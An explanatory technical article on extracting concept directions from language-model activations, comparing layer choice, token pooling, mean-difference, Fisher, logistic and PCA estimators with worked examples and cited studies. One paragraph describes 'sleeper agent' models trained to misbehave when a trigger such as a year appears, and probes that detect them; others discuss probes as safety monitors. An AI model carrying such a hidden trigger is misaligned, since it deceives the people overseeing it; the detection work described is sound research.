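# Extracting concept directions from language-model activations: how layer, token pooling and PCA change what a probe measures

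## What is an activation probe, and what choices go into one?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable, from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Nearly all probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. The probe does not change the language model.

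Neuroscientists used a similar method earlier, applying linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what information the brain represents at a given moment (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces the use of the method in language processing to two 2015 papers in which researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to every layer of several image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the pictured object fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed, with almost no increases along the way.

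By 2026 probes had reached commercial products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of its Gemini model. Probes are cheap because the model computes its internal numbers anyway and the probe adds only its own arithmetic, whereas checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the bill. Other probes give a warning before the model has written anything, for instance that its answer is likely to contain an invented fact. But *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that in every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected such errors at least as well as the probe. Gemini is also an unusual subject, since most of the 2026 research on probes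 consists of preprints about open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of modest size.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Inside the model each token starts as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers: 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B, two of the three models that Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore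 write the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are the contributions of the two blocks in each layer. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value at each token after each layer is a hidden state, or activation, which usually holds several thousand numbers. Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

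### What it means to call a concept a direction

A hidden state is a point in a space with several thousand axes. Single axes seldom mean anything by themselves. Barez and colleagues explain why: no operation in the residual stream singles them out, so a concept may lie along any slanting line through the space. A direction is such a line, given as a vector $w$ of length 1. To call truthfulness a direction is to say that the states of true statements lie further along $w$ than the states of false ones. The probe score measures how far along a given state lies:

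$$s = w^\top h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

The idea that models store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and whether it is true is an empirical question. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation in some settings. Linear probes succeed for many concepts, which supports the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. Several studies have also found representations with a curved or otherwise nonlinear form, which is evidence against the strong version, that all concepts are directions.

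Take an invented model whose hidden states have only three numbers, and an invented truth direction $w$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Five statements that played no part in finding $w$ get these scores:

| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is frozen water | true | (3, 1, 0) | 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.6 |
| Peru is in South America | true | (1, 2, 4) | 0.6 + 1.6 + 0 = 2.2 |
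| Seven is a prime number | true | (2, −1, 1) | 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4 |
| Whales are fish | false | (1, 1, 3) | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.4 |
| Rome is in Norway | false | (−1, 0, 2) | −0.6 + 0 + 0 = −0.6 |

The third number in each state varies a good deal, but its weight is zero, so the probe ignores it.

AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Three true and two false statements make six pairs. "Ice" and "Peru" beat both false statements, which gives four wins. "Seven" beats "Rome" but loses to "Whales". The probe wins five pairs of six, an AUROC of 0.83. A useless probe would win half of its pairs on average, so chance is 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. (A tie counts as half a win.)

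AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or adding 10 to each would not change it. It can be computed without choosing a threshold above which a score counts as "true", but a deployed probe needs one. With a threshold of 2.0, the probe would label "Ice" and "Peru" as true but miss "Seven". Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would capture all three true statements, but the probe would also label the false statement "Whales" as true.

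### From a pair of sentences to a score

Suppose we want to find $w$ for a truth probe on a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. One of the training examples is the pair "The city of Lyon is in France." and "The city of Lyon is in Japan."

*Writing and labelling the texts.* These two sentences form a contrastive pair: they differ in truth and in as little else as possible. But a probe trained on this pair alone could just as well learn to tell France from Japan as true from false. In a careful dataset, the true statements would also include "The city of Osaka is in Japan." The researcher chooses the topics, the wording, the labels, and whether to format each text as a chat. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing can only find concepts that someone has defined precisely enough to label.

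As the model processes each sentence, a program saves its hidden states. A sentence of eight tokens, counting the full stop, produces 8 × 32 = 256 vectors across 32 layers, or about a million numbers. The researcher also chooses whether to record the residual stream or the output of a single block.

*Picking a layer.* Most probes use the states from one layer, which leaves eight vectors per sentence. The researcher can fix the layer beforehand or try all 32 and keep the best. Trying them all requires a set of examples, called selection data, that is separate from the final test data.

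*Pooling* reduces the eight tokens' vectors to one vector or one score. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden states for "The city of Lyon is in" are the same in both sentences, and only those at the country's name and the full stop differ. Taking the last token keeps only the full stop's state, while taking the mean averages the two informative states with six that are the same in both sentences.

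To estimate the direction from a few hundred pairs, a researcher can subtract the average activation for the false examples from the average for the true ones, train a classifier, or use principal component analysis (PCA) to look for the direction of greatest variance.

*Scoring held-out text.* The probe scores statements that were not used in any earlier step, and the result is its AUROC on them. If the earlier statements were about cities, the researcher must choose whether to test on more statements about cities or on a different topic, such as chemistry.

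Published probes differ at each of these steps. The table compares two of the studies above with *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a model's training data to its answers.

| Choice | Sadeghi and Becker | *LUMOS* | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | questions with true or false answers; positive or negative reviews | questions with a correct or an incorrect answer | cyberattack requests and harmless requests |
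| Layer | fixed in advance, relative depth about 0.44 | the best on a development set | one from the middle of the model |
| Pooling | last token | last token | mean of the token scores in the simplest probe; maxima and learned weightings in others |
| Direction | a formula that runs from the mean difference to a covariance-adjusted version | logistic regression, a standard trained classifier | weights trained by gradient descent |
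| Held-out text | two held-out sets from the same datasets | a separate test set | test sets that all differ in kind from the training data |

### Why only held-out scores carry information

Suppose a linear probe is trained on 400 sentences, each with a state of 4,096 numbers. To give every sentence its required score, the probe must satisfy 400 equations, one per sentence, and it has 4,096 adjustable weights. If no state is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists whatever the required scores are. The probe could therefore fit all 400 "true" and "false" labels even if they were assigned by coin toss.

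A classical result gives the exact limits. For $n$ points in general position (no accidental alignments) in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear rule without an offset can reproduce is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

out of $2^n$ possible ones. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) credits the count to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, with an equivalent result by Thomas Cover in the 1960s. In two dimensions, three points allow 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of 8 labellings, and four points allow 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of 16. As *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes, the share is always 100% up to $n = d$ and exactly half at $n = 2d$. For states of 4,096 numbers, then, a linear rule can reproduce every labelling of 4,096 examples and half of all labellings of 8,192. Few probing datasets are that large.

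Any probe, even a worthless one, should therefore be expected to reach perfect accuracy on its training examples. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements would be "entirely meaningless" if a probe had enough features to fit random labels. The coin-toss rule fails on held-out text because random labels have no pattern that generalizes. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested this on three models that process images as well as text, using balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, with 0.5 as chance). Probes trained on random labels averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 on held-out examples, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. On the same hidden states, probes that distinguished inputs with the image from inputs without it peaked at 0.99 or higher.

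*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a variant of this control that shuffles the training labels, keeps the hidden states and test labels unchanged, and repeats the procedure. The resulting score comes from the balance of the labels or from the fitting procedure, and is the chance baseline for the real probe.

A probe can also score well by luck on a single split into training and test examples. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the code a model was about to write would pass its tests, and reported a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits. A baseline using only prompt length reached 0.657, well above chance, so part of a probe's score could come from prompt length.

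High dimension also means that when one linear rule separates the training examples perfectly, infinitely many others do too, and they point in different directions. Which of them is taken as "the" truth direction therefore depends on the estimation method as well as the data.

### Prediction, representation and use

Researchers cite good held-out scores in support of three claims, which need different evidence. The weakest is that a linear rule can predict the label from the hidden state. A stronger claim is that the direction represents the concept itself rather than something that correlates with it in the data. The strongest is that the direction helps produce the model's output.

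A held-out score directly establishes only how well a probe predicts, and sometimes good prediction is enough. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as a certain year, appeared in the prompt. In a 2024 study, researchers computed a direction from question-and-answer pairs about whether the model was doing something dangerous. None of the pairs included an example of the trigger or the misbehaviour, yet the direction picked out the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. A safety filter can use such a direction even if nobody knows why it works. But the score holds only for text like the test text. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which is a serious defect in a product whose users paste in whole documents.

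A probe can predict a label perfectly without measuring the concept the label names. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to distinguish a model's states during deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems (abduction is inference to the best explanation). At 80% of the model's depth, the probes reached 100% balanced accuracy on held-out problems, and a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles put the probability of such a result by chance below 1 in 5,000. But each type of problem also had its own format, and format accounted for the entire separation. Neither held-out testing nor shuffling labels could have revealed this, because format matched the label in the test problems too. Detecting such a confound requires texts in which the concept and the confounding feature don't always occur together.

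To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers must change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes. A model can carry information that its later layers never use, and the experiments Belinkov reviews have mixed results. In a 2018 experiment, using a probe for grammatical number to adjust the states improved a model's performance on sentences that tested subject-verb agreement. In a 2021 experiment, removing properties that probes could predict well did not necessarily hurt the model's predictions much. *Detection Without Correction* reports that steering, which adds a probe's direction to the hidden state, did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven models it tested. Those models may still use the information, because Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models, the direction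 that best predicts a concept differs from the direction that best changes it.

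## Why do different estimators give different directions from the same activations?

Taking the difference between two class averages and training a classifier can give almost perpendicular directions, even with the same labels and the same hidden states from the same layer and token. This happens because the two procedures optimize different quantities.

### What each estimator optimizes

The mean difference is

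$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average hidden state of the positive examples and $\mu_0$ that of the negative ones. Of all directions of length 1, it puts the most distance between the average scores of the two classes. How widely the individual scores scatter around those averages plays no part in the calculation.

The Fisher discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, does allow for scatter. It maximizes the squared gap between the class averages divided by the variance of the scores within the classes:

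$$J(w)=\frac{(w^\top\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W\,w},\qquad w_{\mathrm{LDA}}\propto\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, a square table with one row and one column for each number in the hidden state. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each number among examples that share a label, and the other entries measure how strongly two numbers rise and fall together. Sadeghi and Becker note that if both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

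Logistic regression converts the score into a probability,

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

and an algorithm adjusts $w$ and the offset $b$ until the labels in the training data are as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) contrasts this objective with that of the linear support vector machine (SVM), which maximizes the margin, the distance between the separating boundary and the nearest examples.

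The Fisher discriminant and logistic regression agree in the ideal case. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the log-odds that a state $h$ is positive equal $\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}h$ plus a constant, which is the discriminant's score. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data. Probing datasets are limited, and with fewer examples than dimensions, a linear rule can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly. When it can, the logistic direction approaches the maximum-margin direction as the regularization penalty weakens, so it depends partly on the penalty setting.

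### A coordinate with no signal that still improves the probe

Take an invented model whose hidden states have two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Negative examples centre on (0, 0) and positive ones on (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class both numbers have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8: when one is unusually high, the other usually is too. The discriminant is

$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

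Its cosine with the mean difference is $1/\sqrt{1.64}$ = 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees.

The mean-difference score is $h_1$. Its class averages are 1 apart, and its standard deviation within each class is 1. The discriminant's score is $h_1-0.8h_2$. Its class averages are also 1 apart, because $h_2$ has the same average in both classes. However, its within-class variance is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. For Gaussian classes with equal variance, AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $d'$ is the gap between class averages in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The discriminant therefore has a $d'$ of 1.67 and an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 1 and 0.76 for the mean difference.

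A probe that read only $h_2$ would score exactly 0.5, but $h_2$ carries information about the noise in $h_1$, and the discriminant uses it to subtract that noise. A negative example at (1.2, 1.5) looks positive by $h_1$ alone, because 1.2 is closer to 1 than to 0. But its $h_2$ is 1.5 above average, so we expect its $h_1$ to be about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 too high, and subtracting this gives a corrected score of 0. The same correction moves a positive example at (0.1, −1) from 0.1 to 0.9.

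The weights of a good probe are therefore a poor guide to where a concept is. Halving the scale of $h_2$ would change the discriminant to (1, −1.6) and leave the AUROC the same, but the weight largest in magnitude would then be on $h_2$, which does not differ between the classes.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

The choice between the two formulas is not all or nothing. Sadeghi and Becker use a family of directions with one adjustable number, $\lambda$:

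$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The within-class scatter has its own set of perpendicular axes (PCA finds axes of this kind without labels). Along an axis with variance $e_k$, the formula divides the mean difference by $e_k+\lambda$. With a small $\lambda$, high-variance axes lose most of their weight. With a very large one, the formula divides every axis by nearly the same amount, which leaves the mean difference. In the two-number example:

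| $\lambda$ | Direction | Cosine with the mean difference | Standard deviation of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Any $\lambda$ above zero lowers the AUROC here because we know the covariance exactly. Sadeghi and Becker had to estimate theirs in spaces of several thousand dimensions, using 2,944 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, so the discriminant's formula can't be used. A tiny $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the family approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the variation among training examples with the same label. Along that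 direction, all positive training examples get one score and all negative ones get another. The training data look perfectly separated, but only because there were too few examples to show any scatter in that direction.

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations, so Sadeghi and Becker measure it in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. $\tau$ is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A $\lambda$ of 1 would be 100$\tau$ in LLaMA, giving a direction close to the mean difference, but less than a thousandth of $\tau$ in Gemma, where it would hardly regularize. Researchers who use the same fixed $\lambda$ for different models are therefore in effect changing the estimator.

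For truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models, AUROC on held-out text peaked between $\tau$ and 3$\tau$, at 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference it was between 0.60 and 0.89. The best value of $\lambda$ was not a lucky pick, since choosing it on one held-out set and scoring on the other gave 0.957 to 0.983. The directions at the probing end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. (Steering generally worked best nearer the mean difference.)

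Gemma's mean difference was the worst probe, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker explain that most of the length of its sentiment direction lies along directions that do not carry the concept. This can happen even without correlated noise. Suppose one number in the state has variance 10,000 and a class gap of 10, while another has variance 1 and a gap of 3. The mean difference, (10, 3), points mostly along the first number and reaches an AUROC of 0.53, while the second number alone reaches 0.98.

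### Filter and pattern

Neuroscientists had the same problem with classifiers trained on brain scans and electrode recordings. In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues asked in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* which methods let researchers draw conclusions about the underlying brain processes. For example, a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates. Haufe and colleagues' conference paper from the same year, *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models*, distinguishes forward models, which express the measurements as a function of the underlying signals, from backward models, which recover the signals from the measurements.

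The weights of a backward model are a filter, a recipe for isolating the signal. The weights of a forward model are a pattern, and they show how the measurements change when the signal changes. A probe's direction is a filter. The identity that turns a filter $w$ into its pattern $a$ is

$$a\propto\Sigma_h\,w$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the hidden states, with both classes together. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes*, which used the method to map the brain areas behind a speech decoder's choices, gives the general version for several signals at once. It has an extra factor, but for a single signal that factor only changes the length of $a$.

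In the two-number example, with equally many positive and negative examples, the gap between the classes adds 0.25 to the variance of $h_1$:

$$\Sigma_h\,w=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.61\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight on $h_2$ has vanished, and what remains is the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds in general. If $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, then $\Sigma_h=\Sigma_W+\pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$. Multiplying the discriminant by the first term returns $\Delta\mu$ itself, and multiplying it by the second returns a multiple of $\Delta\mu$:

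$$\Sigma_h\,w_{\mathrm{LDA}}=\Delta\mu+g\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $g$, the gap between the class averages of the discriminant's score, is a single number, so the sum points along $\Delta\mu$. The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference are thus the filter and the pattern of the same signal, and a researcher can compute either from the other. For a logistic or regularized probe, the conversion still gives a pattern, but usually not exactly the mean difference. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same conversion to an SVM because correlations among the inputs can shape its raw weights.

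### Why a logistic probe can miss the truth direction

In a related argument about truth, Marks and Tegmark consider a model that represents truth along a direction $\theta_t$ and an unrelated feature along a direction $\theta_f$ that is not perpendicular to $\theta_t$. This may well be common, since a model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular. They also assume that the unrelated feature varies as much among true statements as among false ones.

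The mean difference then recovers $\theta_t$, because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes and cancels out. A logistic probe doesn't recover $\theta_t$, because variation along $\theta_f$ also shifts the scores along $\theta_t$, and the probe separates the classes better by leaning away from $\theta_f$. This happened in the two-number example, where most of the noise ran along the diagonal (1, 1) and the discriminant ended up 84 degrees from it. The logistic probe found a good boundary, but even with no feature confounded with the label, the perpendicular to a good boundary need not be the direction along which the model represents truth.

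Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction to the mean difference only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. Otherwise, they use the plain mean difference. In the example, if $h_1$ and $h_2$ were uncorrelated in some new kind of text, subtracting $0.8h_2$ would add noise instead of removing it, and the discriminant's AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.71, below the mean difference's 0.76.

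The experiments used three LLaMA-2 models and simple statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. On unfamiliar datasets, the plain mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model. These results cover only one model family and a narrow kind of statement.

The argument also depends on the other feature being independent of truth. In true statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France", the city and the country are also closely associated, so the mean difference includes that association as well as truth. Adding negated statements, which are false when the city and country are closely associated, improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets.

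### Three estimators on the same conflicts

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares three estimators for predicting which instruction a model will follow when a developer's standing instructions contradict a user's request. The 41 conflicts include "answer in JSON" versus "answer in plain English", and a program checks which instruction the answer followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of trials.

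They trained three probes to predict the winner from the hidden states, using equal numbers of both outcomes. The probes were the mean difference, the covariance-adjusted mean difference (the Fisher discriminant with a tiny $\lambda$ of $10^{-6}$), and logistic regression. For comparison, they gave another classifier only the type of conflict, the phrasing of the two instructions, and which side had which instruction, without any hidden states. The table gives balanced accuracies and the average absolute cosines between the directions.

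| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: mean difference | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy: covariance-adjusted | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy: logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy: no hidden states | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cosine: mean difference and covariance-adjusted | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Cosine: mean difference and logistic | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
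| Cosine: covariance-adjusted and logistic | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

The cosines are low. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so 0.022 is not far above chance. The covariance-adjusted and logistic directions would be identical given unlimited Gaussian data, but their cosine here is only 0.296. Part of the reason may be that $\lambda$ is very small. If the activations have about the scale that Sadeghi and Becker measured in the same model, $10^{-6}$ is roughly a ten-thousandth of $\tau$, well below the values that worked best for them.

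Balp-Straffon and colleagues report error rates of 19%, 3% and 8% for their three Llama probes. These rates contradict their conclusion that "equally accurate probes point in different directions" and their description of the three probes as "classification-equivalent" in a figure caption. The paper does not reconcile that label with the error rates. The caption also wrongly describes the three directions as perpendiculars to the same separating plane. A plane has only one perpendicular, apart from its sign and length, so three different directions must belong to three different planes.

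The accuracies and cosines also cover different layers. On Llama, the accuracies are each method's best, which came at layer 14 for the mean difference, layer 26 for the covariance-adjusted version and layer 20 for logistic regression. The cosines are averages across layers at the last token of the prompt, so they do not measure the angles between the three probes whose accuracies appear in the table. The accuracies also do not compare the estimators at the same layer. The low cosines still show that the estimators disagree at a typical layer.

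The mean difference improves on the classifier without hidden states by only one percentage point on Llama and not at all on the other two models. A plausible reason is that some conflicts nearly always end the same way. The average "developer wins" state then comes from a different mix of conflicts than the average "user wins" state, and the mean difference partly reflects that mix. The covariance-adjusted probe beats the same baseline by 17 points on Llama, so it must use information beyond the type of conflict and the phrasing.

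The covariance-adjusted direction steered Llama poorly despite its higher accuracy. On four of the conflicts, adding it raised the share of coherent answers that followed the developer only from 13.2% to 15.6%, and it also caused refusals and repetition. Training a separate logistic probe for each conflict and averaging the four directions raised the share to 53.0%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference, so their results don't show whether it would have worked even better.

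## When does PCA find the concept, and when does it find something else?

The mean difference, the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression all use labels to find a direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) does not. It takes a set of vectors, subtracts their average from each, and finds the direction of length 1 along which they vary most:

$$v_1=\underset{\|v\|=1}{\arg\max}\; v^\top C\,v$$

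Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The solution $v_1$ is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue, which equals the variance along $v_1$. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Since labels play no part, PCA finds a concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation in the vectors it receives. Researchers give it different vectors for four different purposes:

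- to find a direction in the hidden states of many texts, positive and negative together;
- to find a direction in the differences between the two members of each contrastive pair;
- to shrink hidden states from thousands of numbers to perhaps 64 before training a probe;
- to find directions of unwanted variation, such as topic or length, and remove them.

### The reading-vector procedure

Most work that uses PCA to look for concepts follows *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023), which introduced a method called linear artificial tomography (LAT). The result of LAT is called a reading vector. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) applies the idea to computer programs, and we use its example to describe the procedure below.

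1. Collect pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect program for the same task.
2. Wrap each program in a prompt. One kind of prompt asks the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code, and breaks off where the model would have to name the amount. Another kind tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect implementation. The second kind gives away the label, so Ribeiro and colleagues use it only to find the direction, never to test it.
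3. Save the hidden state at every layer, either at the last token or averaged over the response.
4. Subtract one member of each pair from the other, in random order. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describe this as multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random.
5. At each layer, take the first principal component of the differences.
6. Fix the component's sign.
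7. Score new programs by projecting their hidden states onto the component.

Step 6 is necessary because PCA does not determine a component's sign. If $v$ is a direction of greatest variance, so is $-v$. Ribeiro and colleagues use a majority rule: at each layer, they choose the sign that gives higher scores to the correct programs in most of the labelled examples. This rule is reliable for a good component but much less so for a weak one. If a component ranks 55% of pairs correctly, a vote over 20 labelled pairs picks the wrong sign about one time in four and ends in a tie another 16% of the time. The labelled examples also have to be separate from the test data. A worthless component has a test AUROC slightly above or below 0.5, and choosing its sign on the test data would turn any score below 0.5 into one above it.

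### When the first component follows the concept

Suppose each pair difference consists of a shift $\delta$, the same for every pair, and noise $\varepsilon_i$ with average zero and covariance $S$:

$$d_i=\delta+\varepsilon_i$$

Random signs make the average difference zero in expectation, so centring has almost nothing to remove. They do not affect the products $d_id_i^\top$, because (−1) × (−1) = 1. PCA therefore works on the matrix

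$$E[d_id_i^\top]=\delta\delta^\top+S$$

If $\delta$ lies along one of the axes of $S$, where the noise variance is $s_\delta$, and the largest noise variance on any other axis is $s_{\max}$, the first component follows $\delta$ exactly when

$$\|\delta\|^2+s_\delta>s_{\max}$$

Without random signs, all the differences point from negative to positive. Their average is $\delta$, which centring subtracts. Only $S$ is left, so PCA returns the main direction of the noise, however large the shift was.

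Take two-number states with noise variances of 0.25 and 4, that is, $S=\mathrm{diag}(0.25,\,4)$:

| | $\delta$ = (1, 0) | $\delta$ = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs: matrix | diag(1.25, 4) | diag(9.25, 4) |
| Random signs: first component | (0, 1), the noise | (1, 0), the concept |
| Centred, fixed order: matrix | diag(0.25, 4) | diag(0.25, 4) |
| Centred, fixed order: first component | (0, 1), the noise | (0, 1), the noise |
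| Mean difference | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

With random signs, the shift must be longer than $\sqrt{3.75}$ = 1.94 for PCA to find the concept. PCA fails at $\delta$ = (1, 0) even though the concept isn't weak. If the noise is Gaussian, the positive member has the higher first number in 98% of pairs, since the difference averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. PCA instead returns the direction of the second number, which ranks half of the pairs correctly.

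More data would not help PCA here, because the first component would only converge more closely to the noise direction. The mean difference does improve with more data. With 100 pairs, its error along the second axis is about 0.2, and this error shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

When $\delta$ does not lie along an axis of $S$, the first component tilts away from $\delta$ towards the noisier axes. For example, a shift of (2, 1) with the same noise gives the matrix with rows (4.25, 2) and (2, 5). Its first component is 24 degrees away from $\delta$, even though the cosine between them is fairly high, at 0.92.

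A mixed but unbalanced order gives an intermediate result. If a share $p$ of the differences have reversed signs, centring leaves $4p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top+S$. At $p = 0.1$, 36% of the concept's contribution remains.

Well-matched pairs help by making $S$ smaller, because whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction. But better-matched pairs do not always give a better probe. Ribeiro and colleagues made incorrect programs by introducing one small bug into a correct one, such as changing a plus to a minus, so that each pair would differ only in the bug. Directions from these pairs were no better. On one benchmark of programs that call external libraries, such a direction separated the artificial pairs accurately, but this accuracy did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs.

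### What the published variants centre

Papers that report using PCA often apply it to different matrices. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares two versions, one applied to pair differences and one to all hidden states. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, also tests two versions. In the table, $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, and both classes have the same number of examples.

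| Variant | Vectors that go into PCA | Matrix that decides the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues | pair differences with random signs | $\delta\delta^\top+S$ |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | pair differences minus their average | $S$, if the order within pairs is fixed |
| Im and Li, differences | pair differences, with PCA measuring variance about their average | $S$, if the order within pairs is fixed |
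| Im and Li, states | all hidden states | $\Sigma_W+\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$ |
| Wu and colleagues, PCA | positive hidden states minus their average | covariance among positive states only |
| Wu and colleagues, LAT | differences between randomly paired states, scaled to length 1 | close to that for all states |

Im and Li illustrate the effect of centring with an ideal case in which every pair shifts by exactly the same vector, $\delta$. The mean difference recovers $\delta$, but PCA on the centred differences is undefined because they have no variance. This problem arises only when the differences are centred and all taken in the same order. If the signs are randomised, the differences lie at $\delta$ and $-\delta$, all their variance is along $\delta$, and PCA recovers the direction perfectly.

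Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that PCA isolates correctness if correctness causes most of the variation between correct and incorrect programs. The centring they describe removes any correctness shift that is the same size in every pair. The method can still work if the size of the shift varies between pairs, because that variation lies along $\delta$ and remains in $S$. In earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues, a PCA direction picked the correct program out of four candidates in at best 41% to 63% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing gives 25%, so the direction contained information about correctness. This means that either the pairs were in mixed order or the shifts varied in size.

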